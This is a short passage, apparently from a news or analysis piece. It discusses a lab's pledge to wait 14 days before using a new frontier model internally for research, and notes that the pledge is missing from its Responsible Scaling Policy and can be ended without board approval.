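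Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is fixed, so a good sales forecast wouldn't shorten it, and it applies to internal use, which most release reviews miss. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic still listed two days later dated from July and doesn't include the wait. Changing that policy requires the board's approval, but the chief executive may be able to end an experiment outside the policy without it.
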